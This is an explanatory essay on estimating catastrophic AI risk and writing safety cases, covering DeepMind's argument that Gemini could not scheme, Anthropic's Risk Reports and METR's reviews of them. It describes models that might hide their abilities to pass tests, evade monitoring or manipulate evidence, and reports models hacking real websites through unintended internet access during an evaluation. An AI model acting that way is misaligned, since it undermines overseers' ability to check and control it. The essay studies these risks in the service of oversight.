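An estimate can also be wrong because the reasoning behind it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a report giving a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe has really given the chance of catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The probability that a decision-maker needs is then:

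P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, P(X | A) is the report's figure of one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so they put the chance of a serious flaw at one in 1,000. They think catastrophe is unlikely even if there is a flaw, and put its probability in that case at one in 1,000 too. The first term comes to just under one in a billion and the second to one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken.

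The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Other mistakes come from modelling the problem incorrectly. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Wanting a particular answer can make such mistakes more likely, which may help explain why NASA's managers thought the Space Shuttle was so much safer than some of its engineers did.

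The main example is a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that its collisions might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists put the chance below two in a billion for each year of operation, in an argument of around 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, which is more than a million times the estimate. The machine had been running for five years when two researchers found a flaw. The physicists had treated the survival of the Earth and Moon as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be around to observe it. The researchers' corrected estimate was lower than the original, at less than one in a trillion a year, so a flawed argument for safety does not mean that the danger is real.

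*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at a later accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, spoke of a more extreme figure, a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would create a dangerous black hole. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that small.

A flaw in the argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than estimated. Ord and colleagues reply to this objection that an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. When an estimate is already high, the correction hardly matters, and 10% might become 10.001%. But their figure of one in a million depends heavily on a guess about how likely the harm is if the argument fails. If that guess is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total falls to two in a billion. The formula shows that the report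 has not established its one-in-a-billion figure, but it can't be used to find the correct one.

The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. The safety analysis for black holes at the Geneva collider gave three arguments. The first was that black holes would evaporate. The second was that any black hole that did not evaporate would keep its electric charge, and only one that lost its charge could be dangerous. The third was that if stable, uncharged black holes could consume the Earth quickly, others like them would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. An AI developer may similarly argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that the model has no inclination to use such an ability, and that monitors would notice if it tried. These arguments give much less protection if they all rest on tests that the model can recognise.

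The formula also shows that even when safeguards are said to be very effective, the chance that they are not running can account for most of the remaining risk. Suppose the developer in the power-grid example claims its safeguards stop 99.99% of added successes, which would leave an added risk of 0.00004 attacks a year. A 1% chance that the safeguards are not running at all contributes 0.004 attacks a year, a hundred times as much.

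Anthropic uses classifiers, which are automatic filters, to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for those chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed, and it later revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Tests of how well the filters withstand attacks could not have revealed that some users' chats were not being filtered.

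Outsiders have found weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning as well. The company's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and criticised the rigour of the overall argument. A poor argument that a risk is low gives readers a reason to put more weight on the second term of the formula, although it is not evidence that the risk is high.

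### The state of AI risk models

Researchers have begun to build larger versions of the power-grid calculation. Jackson and colleagues review one approach, in which analysts choose scenarios, break each into steps, estimate the damage without AI, and then use a model's test scores to estimate how much it helps at each step. One research team has applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack to estimate whether AI brings in more attackers, lets each one attack more often, makes success more likely, or increases the damage.

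Other researchers use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability for each link. A network can include the victim's defences as well as the attacker's abilities, and analysts can update it when new evidence arrives. A standard network cannot represent a loop in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

These models are already useful for finding the steps where a safeguard would reduce harm the most. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage and still rank the possible safeguards in the same order. The ranking helps a developer decide which safeguard to build next, but it does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

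The biggest weakness of these risk models is that nobody can check their overall risk estimates, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare them with. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model instead, for example by measuring how much AI helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the risk model's prediction.

Analysts also often treat a model's inputs as independent. The earlier figure of 33% for a five-stage attack, with an 80% chance of success at each stage, holds only if the stages are independent. If an attacker who can manage one stage can manage them all, the attack succeeds 80% of the time. Analysts can avoid this error by estimating the chance of success at each stage given success at the earlier ones, but they then need evidence about how the stages are related. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related, and analysts rarely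 have enough data for all of them.

A risk model can only add up the scenarios its builders have thought of, so several of the workshop's participants concluded that many current estimates are lower bounds. This is a problem for risk acceptance, because a developer needs an upper bound to show that its risk is below a limit.

Expert judgement fills many of the gaps, and language models now simulate some of the experts. Anterola and colleagues note that human experts have checked the estimates of AI's effect in only one of the nine cyberattack scenarios. Simulated experts are cheap and sometimes agree well with people, but this method uses AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems, and they may share blind spots.

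The work by Anterola and colleagues also shows how much a risk estimate can depend on the figure for safeguards. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic withheld in April, would add $67.9 billion of cybercrime damage a year, about 73% of it from phishing and other common attacks. This estimate left out the help AI gives defenders. When they assumed this help cancelled three-quarters of the damage from common attacks, the total fell to $30.7 billion.

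Safeguards would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues had no measurements of whether any company achieves this. They would need to know how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often monitoring fails, and how easily someone could steal an account or the weights. Developers control much of this information, but the share of attacks that safeguards stop is still one of the least certain numbers in the calculation.

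### The dispute over publishing numbers

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (April 2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticized the developers' whole approach to estimating risk. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. It examined the published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the policies stated how much residual risk the company would accept or set out a process for estimating the probability of the dangers.

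Collman and colleagues also objected to how the companies used tests. When testers find no dangerous ability, the model may still have one that they failed to bring out, but several policies treated such a result as showing that the ability was absent. None of the five policies properly allowed for tests that miss something. The policies also concentrated on routes to harm that staff could foresee, which leaves out the risk from unforeseen ones. Collman and colleagues want developers to publish and explain their estimate of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, the error rates of their tests and the residual risk they will accept.

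The best reply comes from defenders of capability thresholds, who argue that nobody can yet support such numbers. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Even in the simple power-grid example, modest uncertainty about two inputs made the highest estimate about 80 times the lowest.

Anthropic has partly answered the criticism since 2025. Its July 2026 policy requires Risk Reports to assess overall risk and to make strong arguments, because the company cannot yet say in detail which tests would be decisive. Some outsiders also review those arguments. But Anthropic still states its main conclusions in words, not numbers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very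 low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers cannot tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold, and they cannot compare "low" with a numerical limit like those used in nuclear power.

Publishing a wide range would avoid most of the false precision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people who must decide have to use rough and disputed probabilities, because nothing better is available. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows one way to collect them. Its researchers asked 272 experts to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk over the next five years. Unsure experts could spread their points widely. Collman and colleagues accept that a published number may be a guess, if the developer says so and updates it.

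Developers could estimate some of the figures they are asked for. Anthropic, for example, plans to have adversarial testers try to defeat its methods for finding misaligned behaviour, and the results could show roughly how often those methods miss it. An estimate of the total risk would be much less certain, because it has to include routes to harm that nobody has thought of.

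## Writing the safety case

Engineers write a safety case to explain where their estimate of the remaining risk came from and why it applies to the system in question. Without that explanation, the estimate is hard to judge. British industry adopted safety cases largely in response to disasters. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, Parliament required nuclear operators to hold a licence, and licensees had to justify the safety of their plants in writing. In 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that offshore operators submit safety cases to the regulator, and the government required this in 1992. Railway companies followed in 1994, and the Ministry of Defence adopted safety cases for its ships and aircraft.

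Before Piper Alpha, inspectors mostly checked platforms against detailed rules. A safety case makes the operator, who knows the plant better than any inspector, responsible for showing that it is safe. This suits AI, because models change faster than anyone can write detailed rules for them. However, the organisation arguing that it is safe to proceed is also the one that wants to proceed.

Suppose the building firm writes a safety case for its work platforms. Its top claim is that the platforms will cause no more than two serious falls a year. This claim rests on sub-claims that the guardrails can hold a stumbling worker, crews fit them correctly, and supervisors close the platforms in high winds. Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as load tests and inspection records. The firm also states its assumptions, for instance that nobody removes a rail to bring in materials.

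A defeater is a doubt that, if true, would defeat the argument. For example, the firm may have run its load tests on new rails when the rails on site are ten years old. The firm can answer this doubt by testing old rails, or it can narrow the claim to platforms with new ones. If it does neither, the manager who opens the platforms needs to know about the doubt and how much risk it adds, because the manager is accepting that risk too.

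### Three arguments for an AI system

A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a certain harm, even if the model or its users tried. It can argue that safeguards would stop the harm. Or it can argue that the model is unlikely to attempt the harm, based on its behavior so far. Most real safety cases combine these arguments.

A safety case is easiest to make when the model is incapable of causing the harm. If a model knows too little chemistry to help anyone make a weapon, the developer doesn't have to show that its filters work or that its users are honest. This argument weakens as models improve. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) considers serious sabotage by its models very unlikely if they cannot reliably do complex technical work and people check their work. It would consider sabotage highly plausible if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with little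 oversight, and AI developers are trying to build models that can do that work.

Tests of inability also stop being useful once a model passes the hardest one available, because the developer can no longer use them to show what the model cannot do or to measure how much better the next model is. Anthropic reached this point in 2026 with an unreleased system it calls Model 2. According to Axios, the company was less confident in its August assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

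In its policy, Anthropic expects that when sabotage first becomes plausible, a developer's safety case can be fairly simple and rely mostly on what the model is unable to do. It expects later cases to need some combination of restrictions on the model's access, checks on its work, and evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive people. These are harder to establish because safeguards can fail and past good behaviour may not continue. If models eventually do much of the research behind the risk assessment, Anthropic wants developers to consider that the models may have manipulated the evidence.

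### Google DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

Google DeepMind published an unusually clear inability argument in 2025. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company considered scheming, which means that a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. They did not try to prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro had good aims. They argued that it could not cause severe harm inside the company even if its aims were bad. The argument has two premises:

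1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, and the model only has to lack one of the two abilities. The researchers supported the first premise by comparing the model with an employee. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. To support the second premise, they gave the model five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and it did poorly.

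*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six spent about a day a week for three months trying to refute the safety case. They used a method called Assurance 2.0, which requires the author of a safety case to remove or answer every credible doubt that could change its conclusion. The team checked the logic, looked for such doubts (called "defeaters"), weighed the evidence, and wrote "counter-cases", structured arguments that the original case does not justify its conclusion.

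The reviewers first struggled to work out what DeepMind was claiming. The top claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm", but the supporting argument covered only harm through scheming. The paper also did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Nor could they tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and products used by billions of people. The scope matters because a model that writes code for Android could do far more damage than one confined to a research group.

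The reviewers then challenged the first premise with two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Neither accident required exceptional stealth. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage alone refutes the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind could narrow the premise to deliberate harm, but it would still have to explain why oversight that missed these mistakes would catch sabotage.

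The evidence for the second premise was weaker than the number of tests suggested. Nine of the eleven awareness tests depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They thought two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim and two were weak evidence against it.

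To weigh a result, Barrett and colleagues asked how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

strength of evidence = P(result | claim true) ÷ P(result | claim false)

In a hypothetical example, a model without situational awareness fails a test 95% of the time, while a model with it fails 60% of the time, perhaps because it is bad at using the tools. A failure is therefore about 1.6 times as likely if the model lacks awareness. Starting from even odds, eleven independent failures would raise the probability that the model lacks awareness to over 99%. Three would raise it to only about 80%, leaving a one-in-five chance that the model is situationally aware.

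The reviewers gave no such numbers because they thought the inputs were too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on these tasks, and weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. A model that hid its abilities would have failed both sets of tests, so the "or" in the second premise gives less protection than it seems to. Barrett and colleagues wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both abilities.

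DeepMind's researchers had already listed many of these doubts. They acknowledged, for example, that models might act too fast for people to follow, and that a developer might, for economic reasons, oversee its models less strictly than it oversees its employees. They expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months. But they did not estimate how much risk the doubts left or explain why it was acceptable. The reviewers argue that a developer cannot accept a residual risk without working out what it is accepting. They also point out that DeepMind is trying to make its models better at planning and at understanding their surroundings, although the case depends on the models lacking these skills.

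Two of the counter-cases go beyond the tests. One is the claim that DeepMind never described its human oversight in enough detail for anyone to judge it. The other is that product testing alone cannot justify a high-stakes decision without evidence about the organisation that makes the product. Makers of aircraft and medical devices must show that they control changes to the product, that their staff are competent, and that someone has the authority to stop a release. DeepMind's paper contained no comparable evidence, although it listed economic pressure as a threat to its argument.

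Barrett and colleagues judged the paper by the standard for a real deployment decision, which may be unfair. Google cited it in the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the reviewers could not establish whether anyone had relied on it when deciding to release the model. They thought that, as research, it was better argued than most public justifications for releasing a model, and they said its gaps were typical of the field. If Google relied on it, the gaps are serious, because the paper's most important premise was an untested analogy with human employees.

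### Anthropic's Risk Reports

DeepMind's paper covers one danger from one model, while Anthropic's Risk Reports are meant to cover the catastrophic risks of everything the company does. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, requires a report every three to six months. Each report has to cover every model the company has released, along with any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. The information can be at most 30 days old when the report is published.

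In a report, Anthropic must describe how its models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their capabilities and behavior, and the safeguards in place. It must assess the absolute risk that remains from each danger after safeguards, and then the overall risk. It must also review cases where its safeguards differed from what it had previously described, decisions to use new models internally, and safety goals it missed. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks from rivals' models, it must include an analysis of those rivals.

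The policy then requires a risk-benefit determination, in which Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and why. Here the company moves from assessing risk to arguing for accepting it. In February, Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because continuing kept the company in a position to choose especially useful applications of AI, make safety practices workable for others to adopt, and inform the world about the technology.

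That is a weak test. The main benefit it counts is Anthropic's continued place among the leading developers, which Anthropic has an interest in valuing highly. The executive summary does not specify how much risk would outweigh that benefit. A company that sincerely believes it is more responsible than its competitors could use the same reasoning to justify a much larger risk. Still, the requirement makes the company write down its reasoning, so outsiders can at least see how much it depends on that belief.

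The February report centred on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risks from sabotage and from known chemical or biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It rated the risk from new kinds of chemical or biological weapon as low, with substantial uncertainty. In April Anthropic issued a separate report on the risk that Mythos Preview would take harmful actions on its own. Anthropic said the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released but still sometimes took concerning actions.

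By August the ratings had worsened. Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment to "low", and it now also describes the risk from automated research as low. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* explains the company's new rating of "low but not negligible" for chemical and biological weapons. After discovering that its filters had been off for contractors' chats, Anthropic had a model reread all 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197, most of them from Anthropic staff or deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly malicious use. Anthropic still raised the rating, because a failure unnoticed for 11 months made other unknown failures more likely.

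The argument about misalignment fills a large part of the August report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out how it works. Anthropic first divides misalignment into known problems, unknown problems that affect a model's behaviour widely, and unknown problems that appear only in particular situations. It then breaks down the risk from each type:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

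Known misalignment certainly exists, so the first factor is high, but Anthropic argues that the other two are low. For unknown, widespread misalignment, it argues that the misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Its case depends almost entirely on this claim, because safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports this with eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's methods of checking on them. Many of the other claims depend on this one. Anthropic treats the absence of observed severe misalignment as evidence that there is none, which is reasonable only if the models could not have hidden it. If the first claim is wrong, several of the low factors become doubtful together, and multiplying them no longer gives a small risk.

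The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the first claim is probably true for now but doubts that Anthropic would notice if it were false. During one of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Together, the eight claims would have supported a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it was less certain than before. Mowshowitz agrees with that choice, which is a sensible way to allow for a flawed argument.

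### Looking for evidence of safety

The most damaging criticism of safety cases arose from an aircraft accident. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005.

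*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire hazard and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The hazard had been there for decades, but the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They were therefore less likely to look for it, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job.

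Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that this problem is built into the method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warns that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, and it affects honest people too. An engineer who asks whether a test result is consistent with safety will usually find that it is, so it is better to ask whether the same result would be likely if the system were dangerous. Leveson prefers hazard analysis, in which engineers first identify the ways a system could cause harm and then design it to prevent each one.

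Anthropic's August argument shows some signs of this bias. It lists eight pathways by which misalignment could lead to catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely or that safeguards would stop it. Mowshowitz objects that ruling out eight dangers is little evidence against a ninth if Anthropic chose the eight and prepared for them in advance. The LessWrong post also finds the claim that the list is sufficient unsatisfying, because it seems to rest only on Anthropic having tried hard to think of other pathways.

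But Anthropic also published a lot that an advocate would have left out. Besides the missing filters, it disclosed that contractors at a data-labelling firm had obtained unauthorised access to its systems for several weeks, including two weeks with the unreleased Mythos Preview, according to Clubic. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports and changed his mind because of such disclosures. They show that the authors were willing to record bad news, but not whether they searched hard enough for it. It was outsiders who told Anthropic about the contractors' access.

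Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would begin by asking what could go wrong. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by the people who operate the equipment, who know its faults and have to live with them. Such authors would know more, but they would still have an interest in the result. At an AI company, the people who know a model best are often those who built it and want to release it.

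Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to assess the case by trying to show that the system is *not* safe, an approach they take from Leveson. Reviewers should work out how the system could cause harm before they read the developer's list, because the list will influence what they think of. Developers should identify the weakest parts of their argument and state in advance what evidence would overturn it. The company should sign the case as a whole instead of naming individual staff, so that criticism of the argument doesn't become criticism of a colleague.

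In August, Anthropic tried a quicker form of challenge by asking a copy of Claude Mythos 5 to review the misalignment section. The model had access to internal messages, confidential documents and source code, and finished in 24 minutes. According to Clubic, it called the section honest and broadly faithful to what Anthropic believed. It also objected that one passage was more reassuring than the facts supported, because a system for keeping certain research data out of training had failed repeatedly. The objection was useful, and no human could have read so much material so quickly. But Mythos 5 was one of the models under assessment, so its approval is much weaker evidence than its criticism.

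### How a deadline shows in the argument

A safety case seldom includes the launch date, but a reader can look for signs of deadline pressure, such as places where the author used whatever evidence was available instead of collecting what the argument needed.

One such place is an important assumption that nobody has tested, such as DeepMind's comparison between models and employees. Another comes from Anthropic's February claim that Opus 4.6 was far from automating research. By then the model had passed most of the relevant tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The staff knew the model well and may have been right. But a small survey of employees takes days, far less than the months needed to build harder tests.

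Safety cases also reuse evidence from earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, assesses the model's alignment risk by comparison with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had rated Fable 5's risk as very low, and Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning traits. Engineers in other industries also reason this way, and repeating every test for a minor upgrade would take time away from new tests. But an error in the first assessment carries over to the second. Three weeks after the card's date, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, revising the judgement on which the comparison had rested.

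Developers sometimes publish or review evidence only after making the decision it should inform. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.6, it had prepared a report on the risk of sabotage but planned to publish it shortly afterwards. Its staff could use the analysis before the launch, but the public could object only once the model was out. In a more serious example, Anthropic's August report concluded that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. The transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 and the AI Security Institute were direct evidence about such misalignment, but the LessWrong post notes that Anthropic had not yet reviewed them when it published this conclusion.

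None of this proves that a deadline caused the gap, since authors also leave things out through oversight or because nobody knows how to test them. Barrett and colleagues suggest limiting the damage by writing an expiry condition into the case. A developer would state which models and uses the argument covers, and which events, such as a jump in ability or a new incident, would require it to reassess. Unfinished work could also have a due date and an owner, and the developer could commit to restricting the model if the result was bad.

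Outside review is harder to fit into the schedule. The DeepMind review took about four person-months over three months, for a single round with almost no reply from the company. Opus 5 came out about five months after Opus 4.6, with Mythos Preview in between. At that pace, a reviewer who starts on launch day may finish when the company is already preparing the model's replacement. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that developers under commercial pressure will want something quicker, and leave open whether reviewers could work faster or would have to join earlier in development.

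## Who reviews the case and who signs

AI developers' own staff assess the risk, and senior executives, who also answer to investors for revenue, decide whether to accept it. This is much like having the inspector of the building firm's guardrails work for the manager who pays for the crane. The inspector can recommend keeping the platforms closed, but the manager can open them anyway.

### Approval inside the companies

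At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Other staff look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the safety policy. Under that policy, these two make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company.

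The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This extra check depends on the kind of argument Anthropic makes, regardless of the size of the risk. If the chief executive and the officer thought the benefits justified a high risk, the policy would let them proceed without a vote by either body. It also has no rule for what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. The officer can refuse to approve a release but works for a company that the chief executive runs.

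Other staff have some ways to object. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and anyone can report a breach of the policy anonymously. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sensible.

Anthropic can also rewrite the rules. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company issued five versions of the policy between late February and early July 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that people among the executives, on the board or in the Trust could veto a big advance, but calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

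OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns the job of judging safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group only gives advice. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, formally accepts the residual risk and can reject the group's recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

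The framework instructs the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This can prevent needless delay, but it also means that the safety advisers have to consider disruption before they give their advice. Leadership, which is responsible for revenue, can then weigh that disruption again. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published another framework explaining how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but the older document remains the foundation.

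Christiano (2026), a member of OpenAI's oversight committee, estimates in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the chance of an AI takeover is around 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks they should probably slow down now. He was speaking for himself, and he is likely to ask hard questions on the committee. But the committee usually reviews a case after the advisers and executives have done their work, and it depends on what they report.

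An approval process also depends on people lower down being willing to deliver bad news. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with major launches, resigned in October 2026. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz quotes his complaint that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Robinson thought the problem lay in the companies' culture as well as their rules.

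Google leaves the decision to an internal governance body. The February 2025 version of its framework gave several examples, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. A refusal by such a body would carry more weight if its members did not depend on Google's executives, who are responsible for revenue. Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) have published less. Meta's 2025 framework leaves the decision to senior leaders, and xAI's makes particular employees the "owners" of particular risks.

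### When Anthropic must ask an outsider

None of these arrangements requires approval from anyone outside the company. OpenAI may ask outsiders to test a model or its safeguards, but only if it decides that a release warrants such testing and suitable testers are available.

Anthropic has a more definite rule, which grew out of a rehearsal. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the danger that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published their report in October 2025 with one review by its own staff and another by METR. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

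Under the current policy, Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. A report on such a model needs no review if it is published in full, presumably because anyone could then check it. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed this threshold, and it changed the test in July 2026. The company no longer has to treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools are speeding up research but other factors are slowing it down by as much, keeping overall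 progress steady. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may well continue, but the change also makes a compulsory external review less likely.

Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the findings and thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold. If the company agrees, its next heavily redacted Risk Report, due by February 2027, will need an external review.

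Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust has to approve them. The reviewers must understand how tests of AI models can mislead, and their income and reputation must not depend entirely on working with AI companies. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people can be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic.

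Anthropic may withhold material from reviewers only to obey the law or protect its legal rights. After writing their review, they can criticise the company freely as long as they reveal no confidential information. They must also judge whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable.

The schedule is the review's weak point, because comments may arrive more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The board normally receives the report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may make this a requirement.

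### METR's verdict on the August report

The most critical review so far is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. It covers the "low" rating that Anthropic gave to misalignment in August. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to safeguards or to training the models to behave well, which readers would find more reassuring.

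Such a verdict may not last long, because Anthropic's next model will probably be more capable. That would weaken the reviewers' main reason for agreeing, even if the company's safeguards are as good as before.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, which makes the "low" rating weak evidence.

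The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains examples missing from the public one. These examples made them think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since describing a gap in monitoring could help someone exploit it. But someone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

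METR's review was fairly light, since it used only the internal report and not the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the result but did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments. A reviewer may write more cautiously knowing that the company can block publication, but METR's criticism here was not gentle.

METR had much more access for its second review, which covered automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning should come before the danger. If the models had crossed the threshold, though, the company may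 have to prepare sooner.

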